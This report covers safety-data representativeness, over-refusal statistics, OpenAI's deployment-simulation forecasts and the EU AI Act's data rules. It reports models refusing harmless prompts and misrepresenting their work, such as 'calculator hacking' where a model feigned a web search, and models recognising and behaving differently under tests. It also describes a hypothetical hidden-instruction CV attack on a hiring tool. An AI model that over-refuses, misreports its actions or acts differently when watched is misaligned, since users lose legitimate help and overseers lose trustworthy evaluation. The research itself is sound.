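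*TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, found that models often refused nearly half of its harmless prompts. Languages differed more clearly in answer quality than in refusals, with answers in African languages more often off-topic or incoherent. Refusal counts can miss this problem, and safety data alone is unlikely to fix it.

Guard models have similar gaps. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a classifier that screens answers in 17 languages. The classifier missed 4.6% of harmful answers in English but 22.2% in Hindi, although its training data was multilingual.

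### Whether more languages close the gap

Training on multilingual safety data reduces successful attacks, but it can also lower mathematics scores and increase refusals of harmless prompts. Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned models on MSafeTemp and then used DPO. For Apertus 8B, the attack success rate on their multilingual test fell from 10.3% to 1.4%, and refusals of harmless prompts fell from 10.3% to 6.3%. For Olmo 3 7B, the attack success rate fell from 21.5% to 2.9%, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 2.7% to 19.8%. Scores on school mathematics fell by 12 points for Apertus and 7 for Olmo.

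The models improved almost as much in languages missing from the training data as in those it included, so a developer may not need examples of every harm in every language. Improvements are less likely to carry over between languages for harms that depend on local knowledge, such as a slur that outsiders don't recognise.

The quality of translated training data matters as well as the quantity. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a moderation model for Singapore that did worse with naively translated training data. In a Hindi project, 40,000 carefully filtered translations worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

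### Whose judgement the labels represent

Even perfectly translated prompts need labels, and people disagree about what is harmful. Let $q_g(x)$ be the share of group $g$ that considers an answer $x$ harmful, and let $w_g$ be that group's share of the raters. The overall share of raters who call it harmful is

$$q(x) = \sum_g w_g\, q_g(x).$$

Suppose 80% of a minority consider a joke about them harmful, but only 30% of everyone else does. If the minority makes up 20% of the raters, 40% of all raters call the joke harmful, and the majority label is "safe". If the minority makes up half of the raters, 55% call it harmful, and the label becomes "harmful". The label depends on who is on the panel, even when each group's opinions stay the same.

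Small panels add random error. If 40% of a large population considers an answer harmful, a majority of a random panel of five will consider it harmful about 32% of the time. With 101 raters, this happens about 2% of the time.

*DICES Dataset* (2023) introduced an early dataset designed to preserve disagreement among raters. It includes many ratings for each conversation, information about the raters, and the distribution of votes across groups. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) describes the DICES raters as demographically balanced. They judged conversations on harm, bias, misinformation, politics and violations of safety policy. *DICES Dataset* also shows how to measure variation in ratings by race or ethnicity, age and gender. A developer whose users differ from the raters can reweight the groups, which is impossible when a dataset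 contains only the majority label.

Newer datasets cover more places, but they mostly record which answers people prefer rather than which are dangerous. PRISM (Kirk et al., 2024) covers several countries. *PLURAL* (2026) criticises PRISM for lacking diversity of values and leaning heavily towards Western countries, but *PLURAL* presents a rival dataset.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces another dataset, Community Alignment, in which 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least 10 people rated each of 2,582 prompts, and the median rater completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM. Its designers also made the answers more varied, because models tend to give similar answers and raters can't express a preference for a view that none of the options contains.

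Models now often do the labeling, which can introduce further gaps. Lee and colleagues compared 14 judge models with human consensus, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.80 on the original English prompts and 0.65 on translated Korean ones. Thirteen of the 14 models agreed less with the human consensus on the Korean prompts. Automated labels may therefore be least reliable in the languages where safety data is already scarce.

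### Users, affected people and experts

Raters chosen to mirror a model's users may not represent the people most at risk from its answers. When someone asks how to read an ex-girlfriend's messages, she has the most to lose from a helpful answer, but a panel that mirrors users represents her only by chance. The argument for mirroring users is that they suffer when the model refuses too much and know which answers they find useful.

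Giving more weight to the judgments of affected people addresses gaps in annotator coverage, and these people are also more likely to recognise a local insult or threat. But it is hard to decide who counts as affected. Members of a group also disagree with each other, and people who might be harmed by an answer have little reason to consider those who need it. For example, a question about spotting spyware could come from a stalker or from someone being stalked.

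There is a strong case for having experts judge technical dangers, because most people can't tell whether an answer about a pathogen contains a crucial step or something from a school textbook. A larger panel won't help if nobody on it knows. *ROK-FORTRESS* therefore uses Korean policy experts to rank the severity of different disclosures. But experts are scarce, and Neuwinger and colleagues had only one or two for each language they checked, too few to show how opinions vary among its speakers. Technical expertise, such as in chemistry, also gives people no special authority on social questions, such as whether a joke is acceptable.

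These views conflict less if a dataset has separate ratings for the questions that a single "harmful" label combines. Experts can judge whether an answer gives dangerous help, affected people can judge whether it demeans or endangers them, and users can judge whether a refusal would deprive them of something useful. The developer still has to weigh these judgements against each other, but separate ratings at least make clear whose objections the final decision overrides.

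## Testing a safety-trained model against real use

A developer who trains a model on skewed data needs two test sets. A representative set, drawn at random from real requests, estimates how often behaviors such as needless refusal occur in real use. A hard set of harmful, adversarial and borderline prompts estimates how the model handles requests that are rare in a random sample. Failure rates on the hard set don't estimate failure rates in real use, because the mix of prompts is different.

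### From benchmark rates to traffic rates

If requests of type $k$ make up a share $p_k$ of traffic and the model refuses a fraction $f_k$ of them, it refuses a share $\sum_k p_k f_k$ of all requests. The table shows an invented example for a million requests.

| Request type | Share of traffic | Refusal rate | Requests | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.1% | 95% | 1,000 | 950 |
| Borderline | 1% | 20% | 10,000 | 2,000 |
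| Ordinary | 98.9% | 0.05% | 989,000 | about 495 |

The model refuses about 3,445 requests, and about 2,495 of those refusals are wrong, which is about 0.25% of all traffic but about 72% of all refusals. On a hard test with equal numbers of harmful and borderline prompts, only 17% of the same model's refusals would be wrong.

A random sample of 10,000 requests would contain about 25 wrong refusals, enough for a rough estimate of their rate, but only about ten harmful requests and most likely no harmful answers. The hard test, by contrast, misses wrong refusals of ordinary requests. If the refusal rate for ordinary requests rose tenfold, to 0.5%, total wrong refusals would nearly triple, but the hard test's results would not change.

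### Why the conversion can go wrong

A developer can combine the two tests by taking each request type's share from traffic and its refusal rate from the hard set, but only if the hard prompts resemble real requests of that type. Refusal rates vary widely between over-refusal benchmarks. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a group of recent models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest but 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject. In the invented example, these rates would imply between 40 and 4,520 wrong refusals of borderline prompts per million requests.

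The result also depends on which parts of a system the tester counts. On a hard subset of *OR-Bench*, a separate classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Nearly three quarters of the apparent over-refusal came from the classifier, so retraining the model would not remove that share.

Graders make mistakes too, like the invented classifier that made harmful conversations look more than ten times as common as they were. Let $\theta$ be the true rate of some failure, $r$ the share of real cases that a grader catches, and $f$ the share of other cases that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then

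$$\theta_{\text{measured}} = r\theta + f(1-\theta).$$

In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates what share of views goes to banned content. They point out that if $\theta$ and $f$ are both 0.1%, about half of what the grader flags is a false alarm. A developer can correct the estimate by solving the equation for $\theta$, but needs people to check enough labels to estimate $r$ and $f$ accurately.

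### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI has compared both kinds of test with what happened after release. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, June 2026) describes the company's method, deployment simulation, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, July 2026) gives more detail.

The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with an older model. It cuts off each conversation right after the chosen message, leaving a "prefix", and the new model writes the next reply. For example, if someone asked about a headache and then about mixing painkillers, the new model might receive both questions and the old model's reply to the first, and would answer the second.

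An automated audit searches these answers for new kinds of misbehaviour. For each known kind, the team fixes a grader's instructions in advance and uses the share of answers the grader flags as its forecast. After release, the same grader labels the new model's real answers so the team can check the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with the "Thinking" version of GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The team removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding tool Codex and traffic from other companies' software through the API. The sample therefore represents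 a large part of consumer chat, but not a hospital's chatbot built on the same model. Also missing are people's temporary chats, whose users may well ask more sensitive questions.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others involved dishonesty, such as lying about a tool's results. The team registered forecasts and statistical tests on March 6, 2026, before releasing GPT-5.4. After the release it improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made the final forecasts without having seen the outcomes, but partly after the release. It later corrected two errors in the comparison figures, both of which had favoured the simulation.

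The team compared the simulation with two baselines. The first assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had in production. The second used Challenging Prompts, a hard test set of production prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. To convert failure rates on this set into rates in production traffic, the team fitted a line for each category to the logarithms of both rates, using data from only three earlier models, which gives few points for fitting a line.

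The table covers the nine categories with results from all three methods. Every column of figures except the first shows cases per 100,000 answers.

| Category | Failures on challenging prompts | Estimate from those prompts | GPT-5.2's production rate | Simulation forecast | GPT-5.4's production rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 47.6 | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 12.1 | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
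| Sexual content | 6.7% | 53.9 | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 18.6 | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 6.6 | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 23.7 | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 4.5 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.7 | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Failure rates on the hard prompts are a poor guide even to which problems are most common in production. On those prompts, GPT-5.4 failed on violence two and a half times as often as on sexual content, but in production sexual content was eight times as common as violence. Extremism appeared in production but never in the hard test.

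The simulation was more accurate than the estimate from challenging prompts in six of the nine categories. The registered test gave $p = 0.047$, but the team does not call this result confirmatory because it corrected the figures after seeing the outcomes. With the original March forecasts, $p$ was 0.13. Measured against GPT-5.2's production rates, the simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories but no more accurate on average. Predictions that assumed no change were hard to improve on.

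Williams and colleagues put more weight on categories whose production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For these categories, the simulation's estimate of the new rate was more accurate than the previous rate in 8 of 11 cases, and more accurate than the estimate from the challenging prompts in 4 of 4. Over three releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of these changes in 12 of 13 comparable cases, against 7 of 13 for the challenging prompts. Developers most need to know about these changes, but they only learn which categories changed after release.

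The team measured the error in a forecast as $\max(r_1/r_2,\; r_2/r_1)$, where $r_1$ is the forecast rate and $r_2$ the real one. The median error across all forecasts was a factor of 1.5, which is small enough to tell a common problem from a rare one.

The audit was also meant to find problems nobody had listed. The team knows of only one new problem from this period, "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. A retrospective test indicated that the audit would have found it before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour.

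### Sources of error

Calculator hacking also had the least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the rate in production was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

To find out why forecasts fail, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations are the same, any difference from production must come from the simulated environment or from chance. Comparing this replay with the replay of GPT-5.2's conversations isolates the effect of using older conversations. The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without the error it added, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that its software for generating answers differed from the software used in production, and has since fixed this.

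Over a few months, changes in what users ask made the forecasts only slightly less accurate. This may not hold for a model that attracts new kinds of work. The method also replaces only one answer, so it can't show how a user would react to the new model over a long conversation, although early experiments with several turns didn't improve the forecasts much. Rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, which suggests using the most recent conversations. But OpenAI also changed its system prompts during those weeks, so changes in what users ask may not fully explain the variation.

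Tools make a realistic replay harder. An agent that edits files or sends network requests can't safely repeat those actions on live systems, so another model has to simulate the tools' responses. In a test with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, a model was shown pairs of real and simulated sessions and tried to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the tool simulator had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network access.

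### Whether a model recognises the test

Replayed conversations are also harder to recognise as tests. The team asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as real use or evaluation. It classified 5.4% of production records and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests. Obvious cues, such as exam-style questions, seem to explain most of the difference.

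The results were similar for the model's written reasoning. Mentions of an alignment test appeared in 0.018% of production conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from actual alignment tests. Reasoning about oversight more broadly, which OpenAI calls metagaming, appeared in 0.12% of production conversations and 0.84% to 76% of samples from traditional tests. On all three measures, the simulation was within a factor of 2.6 of production. However, the traditional tests covered coding, mathematics, question answering, cheating and scheming, and none was a benchmark of harmful or borderline requests. Hard prompts taken from real logs, like OpenAI's, may be much less conspicuous as tests.

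Recognising a test could make a model refuse more and so look safer than it is. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found that, across 37 open models, outright refusals fell by 5.8 percentage points when prompts were framed as hypothetical. But that framing also changes the request, so awareness of being tested may not be the reason. Recognising a test can also make a model refuse less. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that models may comply more readily with harmful prompts if there seem to be no real consequences.

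In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found 5,000 neurons in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, whose activity changed when the model wrote that it was being tested. When they held these neurons at their usual level, the model almost stopped making such statements and refused less often. The loss of the statements explained only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals, while about half occurred because the same neurons also promote refusal directly. A model that mentions a test and then refuses may therefore not be refusing because it noticed the test.

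A model can also detect a test without mentioning it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to write code slightly differently in tests. When they removed every mention of testing they found in the models' reasoning, the models still wrote code differently in tests.

### Public conversations instead of private ones

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so the team tested whether *WildChat* could replace them. The team took about 100,000 random *WildChat* conversations, had newer models rewrite the last answer, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in production. Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the *WildChat* estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. The *WildChat* estimates also correctly predicted which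 of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This is better than one might expect from chats that are two to three years old and whose users agreed to make them public. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and found that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on *WildChat* prompts at a rate similar to production, although the original conversations contained nothing like it.

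The predictions were worst for six categories involving tools and longer tasks, where errors were about 37 times larger than elsewhere. This is unsurprising, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a single greeting. A model's full reasoning also helps a grader judge whether the model lied, but outsiders usually can't read it. Without it, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

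*WildChat* can also be used to compare companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 of its prompts through 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the answers. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models with invented scenarios, and their ranking on the *WildChat* prompts was almost the same as their Petri ranking. This could be because ordinary chats reveal something about serious misbehaviour or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary failures, and the data don't show which.

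### Refusals that depend on the wording

OpenAI's 20 categories don't include over-refusal, so these results don't show how well a replay predicts needless refusals. The team could measure them with this method by adding a grader.

Researchers can also use old logs to study how refusals affect users. A model sometimes refuses one prompt and answers a nearly identical one, and Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compares these cases much as in an experiment. In logs from 15 models, about half of those with precise enough data showed that a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue, while the others showed no clear effect. These results cover refusals in general, including those a developer would want.

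Small changes of wording can also decide whether a model refuses. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) took 2,000 prompts from over-refusal benchmarks and generated five paraphrases of each, for example by making the prompt more formal or softening an alarming word. For every prompt that a model refused, they found the five most similar prompts that it answered. They used differences in how the model processed the prompts to score how strongly each refusal contradicted those answers, and counted high scores as severe contradictions.

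Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but 41% of Mistral's refusals (roughly 204) were severe contradictions, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's (roughly 2). A benchmark that reports only the refusal rate would score the two models equally, even though whether Mistral's users get an answer depends more on how they phrase the question.

The size of that gap is uncertain. Software checked whether the paraphrases kept their meaning, using a lenient threshold, and the team identified refusals by phrases such as "sorry". The score also relies on each model's representations and probabilities, so two models whose refusals are equally inconsistent could get different scores. A simpler check would be to have people confirm that the paraphrases keep their meaning, then count how often the model's decision changes within each group of them.

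### How rare a failure a random sample can reveal

If a failure occurs in a fraction $p$ of conversations, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains none is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

If the failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ conversations is 5% when $pn$ is about 3. A sample of $n$ conversations with no failures is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as about $3/n$, a result known as the rule of three. For 100,000 conversations, the limit is about 0.003%.

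OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. That limit fits the sample size of roughly 200,000 conversations from each earlier model, in which a failure at that rate would occur once on average. But about 37% of samples that size would contain no such failure, and finding none would only rule out rates above about one in 67,000. Ruling out a rate of one in 200,000 takes about 600,000 conversations without a failure.

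Measuring a failure's rate takes more data than noticing the failure. If a failure occurs about once in 20,000 conversations, a sample of 200,000 should contain about ten cases, and the standard error is still about a third of the rate. OpenAI's reported floor is better understood as the rate at which a failure may start to appear at all. For its audit of GPT-5.4's 700,000 production conversations, the team set a more cautious limit by requiring a new kind of misbehaviour to appear at least ten times. This gives a detectable rate of about one in 35,000, assuming the audit notices everything that appears that often.

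The rule of three also assumes independent cases. If a test consists of 2,000 prompts with five versions of each, and the model responds the same way to all five versions of a prompt, the test has only 2,000 independent trials. A perfect score is then consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.15%, five times the 0.03% calculated from 10,000 trials.

The grader also has to catch the failures. If it catches only one in five, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from $3/n$ to $15/n$. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated judges for transaction agents, warns that finding no failures with a judge sets no upper limit unless people have independently checked what the judge misses.

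### Why rare, severe harms need skewed tests

Chatbots handle hundreds of millions of conversations a day, according to Kireyev. At 200 million a day, a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would happen 20 times daily. A simulation with a million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of containing it.

In the invented traffic used earlier to compare target distributions, 10 requests in a million seek help with a dangerous pathogen. Suppose the model helps with 5% of them, or one in every two million requests overall. A tester would need about six million random requests to have a 95% chance of seeing the model help even once. A hard test with 1,000 pathogen requests would produce about 50 such answers.

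If the hard test instead produced no harmful answers, the rule of three would put the failure rate on pathogen requests at no more than 0.3%. Multiplying by their share of traffic gives at most 3 harmful answers in 100 million requests. A random sample would need 100 million requests without a failure to establish the same limit. Using the smaller test assumes that its prompts are as hard as the ones real attackers send and that pathogen requests really are that rare. The first assumption fails when a determined attacker tries hundreds of wordings.

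Testers can also skew a sample of real traffic and correct for it afterwards, which Williams and colleagues suggest for later versions of their simulation. Pinterest already does this every day. It gives each item a chance of selection roughly proportional to

$$w_j = C_j\,(s_j + \epsilon),$$

where $C_j$ is the number of views, $s_j$ a risk score from a classifier, and $\epsilon$ a small constant that gives even safe-looking items some chance of selection. Dobi and colleagues then weight the labeled items by the inverse of that chance, as in the earlier example of the half-harmful sample. This finds rare cases in the logs, but not failures that depend on a new tool or an untried attack.

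Sometimes the request is common enough but the harmful answer to it is rare, because the model chooses its words partly at random. If one answer in 100,000 is harmful, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) estimates that a reliable measurement may take about a million answers to a single prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes sampling from a deliberately less safe model $q$ and weighting the results back to the model $p$ under test:

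$$P(\text{harmful} \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\mathbf{1}\{y \text{ is harmful}\}\,\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\right].$$

An answer that is a thousand times as likely under $q$ as under the tested model counts as a thousandth of a case. It is difficult to make an unsafe model that produces the same harmful answers as the tested model would. If the unsafe model hardly ever writes some of them, the estimate will usually be too low, and the tester may have no sign that anything is missing.

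## The European Union's demand for representative data and foundation models

European law will soon require the data used to develop some AI systems to be "sufficiently representative". A developer who deliberately fills a training set with jailbreaks and spyware requests may well wonder whether that set is legal.

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, doesn't require representative data for most foundation models. It distinguishes AI systems, which are finished products, from general-purpose AI models, its term for foundation models. Only companies that provide high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, must use representative data. Difficulties arise when such a company builds its system on somebody else's foundation model.

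### Which rules apply to whom

The EU published the AI Act in July 2024 and amended it two years later with the Digital Omnibus on AI, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards weren't ready, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated 21 October 2026). Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses listed in an annex to the Act, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

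| Article | Who must comply | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Providers of high-risk systems | Representative data, data governance | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | Documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content | 2 August 2025 |
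| 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Adversarial testing, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | 2 August 2025 |

Under the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. If training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, the law presumes the model poses a systemic risk, though the Commission is reviewing that threshold.

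Neither Article 53 nor Article 55 mentions representative data. If anything, Article 55 gives developers a reason to collect skewed data, because it requires adversarial testing and a random sample of traffic contains few attacks.

### The wording of Article 10

The central requirement, in the third paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 10*, an online copy of the amended text, is that training, validation and testing data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors "in view of the intended purpose". The amendment did not change this wording, which is the same in the older text in Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* (2025).

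The paragraph doesn't define "representative" or specify what the data should represent. If the term means matching the proportions of real use, hardly any safety data qualifies. If it means covering each kind of case that matters, a heavily skewed set can qualify as long as it has enough of each. "Sufficiently" allows some departure from the ideal on either reading, but the Article sets no numerical limit.

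The phrase "to the best extent possible" applies only to errors and completeness. A provider can therefore excuse some wrong labels by showing that it did its best, but can't excuse unrepresentative data in the same way. The allowance for errors matters for synthetic safety data. Safety experts who checked the multilingual dataset disagreed with about a third of the "harmless" labels, and a provider who could have hired such experts would struggle to defend that rate. The Commission's summary, printed above the Article, omits both qualifiers and describes the data as "relevant, representative, and free of errors". The summary isn't legally binding, but a compliance officer who reads only the summary will think the rule is stricter than it is.

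The phrase "in view of the intended purpose" means that what the data has to match depends on the system's purpose. A hypothetical firm might sell a tool for ranking applicants for nursing jobs. Some applicants hide an instruction in their CV, in white text on a white background, telling the software to rank them first. Such CVs are rare, but the firm can argue that a tool must withstand them to rank applicants fairly, and so include far more of them in its training data than it expects to receive. It couldn't use the same argument to justify including a thousand requests about growing pathogens. The law doesn't specifically ban such requests, but it also requires the data to be relevant, and the firm would have to explain how the requests relate to hiring nurses.

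Paragraph 3 also requires "appropriate statistical properties", including, where applicable, with regard to the people the system will be used on. "Appropriate" is a loose standard, and a sample that is half harmful could meet it if the firm knows how it drew the sample. The requirement about people is stricter. For a hiring tool, these people are the applicants, not the recruiters who use it. If the firm has a model write 500 CVs with hidden instructions, and 400 of them have names common in one immigrant community, the tool may learn to treat those names as suspicious, much as an early HaloGuard classifier did with Chinese text. The firm can defend the skew toward attacks but not the skew toward one community. Adding honest CVs with the same names would reduce the problem, and paragraph 2 separately requires providers to look for such biases and take measures against them.

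A developer may need to know people's ethnicity, religion or health to find a bias of this kind. The 2026 amendment moved the permission to process such data from Article 10 to a new *Article 4a* and extended it to providers of other AI systems and models. The extension lets the developer of a foundation model use sensitive data to check whether its model wrongly refuses one group more than another, but doesn't require the check. The developer can use the data only if this is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't be enough.

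### Combining datasets

The last sentence of paragraph 3 is the most useful one for developers of safety data because it allows datasets to meet the required characteristics individually or in combination. A safety dataset therefore doesn't have to be representative by itself.

How much this helps depends on the meaning of "representative". Suppose a safety set has 10,000 requests, half of them harmful, and 0.1% of real requests are harmful. Adding 990,000 harmless requests lowers the harmful share to 0.5%, still five times the real one. Reaching 0.1% would take 4,990,000 harmless requests. If the law requires a miniature of real requests, the sentence helps only very small safety sets. If it requires coverage, one dataset can supply the common cases and another the rare ones, and the final proportions matter much less.

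The sentence fits the practice of testing on both a random sample of real requests and a set of hard ones. It is less clear whether the sentence also allows a representative test set to make up for a skewed training set. That reading seems too generous, since the paragraph applies its criteria to training, validation and testing data alike.

Paragraph 4 limits what a provider can leave out. Datasets must take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the system will operate, as far as its purpose requires. Safety data in English alone would be a poor basis for a Polish hiring tool. Olmo 3.1, for example, looked perfectly safe in English but not on translated prompts. The word "behavioural" may also help the firm justify its white-text CVs, because applicants who try to fool the software are part of the setting.

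### A high-risk system built on someone else's model

Most firms that build a hiring tool today would not train a language model from scratch. Suppose the invented firm pays for access to a large commercial model, writes instructions for ranking nurses and does no training of its own. The model's developer trained it on trillions of tokens and perhaps a hundred thousand safety prompts, and the firm can't inspect any of them.

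Article 10 can be read in two ways. Its data criteria apply to systems that "make use of techniques involving the training of AI models with data". The hiring tool arguably does so, because it runs on a trained model. On this broad reading, the firm is responsible for the quality of data it has never seen. On the narrow reading, only the data that the firm itself uses to develop the tool counts. Since the firm trains nothing, it would then fall under paragraph 6, which applies the criteria only to test data.

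The narrow reading seems more plausible, because the Act gives model providers separate duties and hardly any firm could prove what the broad reading would require. But under the narrow reading, if the firm fine-tunes the model on 2,000 CVs, those CVs must meet the criteria for training data, whereas if it puts the same guidance into written instructions, the criteria cover no training data. This is odd, because the developer's safety training affects the tool's decisions in both cases.

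Fine-tuning doesn't usually make the firm responsible for the model as well. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only in exceptional cases.

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires a model provider to give firms that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do and to comply with their own obligations. *Annex XII* sets the minimum content, which for data includes "the type and provenance of data and curation methodologies". A provider could arguably satisfy this by stating that its safety data consists of filtered prompts from red-teamers and from other models. The firm would not learn how many prompts there were, in which languages, or how many harmless lookalikes accompanied them.

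The firm could demand more details about the model's data on the grounds that it needs them to comply with Article 10. That argument is strong on the broad reading of the article, but on the narrow reading the firm has no duty regarding the model's data and so has little basis for the demand. Either way, the model provider can invoke trade secrets.

If the firm builds on an openly released model, it may be entitled to even less information. Article 53 exempts providers from both kinds of documentation if they publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free licence, unless the model poses a systemic risk. The exemption doesn't require them to publish the training data. The Allen Institute publishes its safety prompts, but a firm that builds on another open model may have only the public summary.

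### What the firm can find out by testing

The firm can still test the model. Suppose 200 of its 10,000 applicants mention work that sounds alarming, such as treating drug overdoses or serving in a bomb disposal unit, and the model refuses to assess a tenth of those 200. Twenty people would then lose their chance of a job because the model was trained on safety data written for a chatbot.

A test on 500 randomly chosen applications would contain only one such refusal on average, while a test on 300 alarming-sounding applications would contain about 30. Article 10 applies to test data on either reading, so the firm has a legal reason to build both test sets. Together they would reveal more about the tool than a description of the training data would.

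The firm can't learn from testing why the refusals happen, however, and its remedies are limited. It can rewrite the model's instructions, switch to another model or fine-tune the one it has, but fine-tuning often weakens a model's ability to refuse harmful requests.

### What public summaries of training data contain

Article 53 also requires providers, including those of open models, to publish a summary of their training content. They must use a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The template has sections on public and private datasets, scraped websites, user data, synthetic data and the removal of illegal content.

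Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for these summaries in January 2026. They found four from smaller providers and a similar document from Microsoft that wasn't labeled as a public summary, but none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The Commission could not enforce the duty to publish them until August 2026, and providers have until August 2027 for models released before August 2025, so the larger companies may have published summaries since the search or may still do so.

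The team scored the five documents against up to 242 questions, giving more weight to the important ones. Transparency covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and usefulness covers whether readers can find and understand it.

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness | Transparency on synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% | 100% |
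| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% | 100% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% | 100% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% | 60% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% | 8.9% |

Small organisations can evidently fill in the form well. The two weakest scores on synthetic data are a concern, because models now write many safety prompts and most of the answers. Hugging Face left out the field for models available on the market but put that information under another heading, which is easy to correct. Microsoft's document lacked many details and whole sections, including the one on user data.

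A summary can score highly without letting a reader judge whether the data is representative. Blankvoort and colleagues quote the Act's description of the summary as "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", and it is mainly meant to help people such as copyright holders enforce their rights. Apertus had the best summary of the five, but readers couldn't have predicted from a list of data sources how often its 8-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers or refused harmless prompts in the tests by Neuwinger and colleagues.

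SpeakLeash used an optional field to explain that Bielik's data focuses on Polish and EU legal and administrative texts and includes Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. This was the most helpful detail for a firm choosing a model. A firm in Warsaw, for example, could use it to judge whether the model suits its applicants. Providers do not have to disclose anything comparable about safety data.

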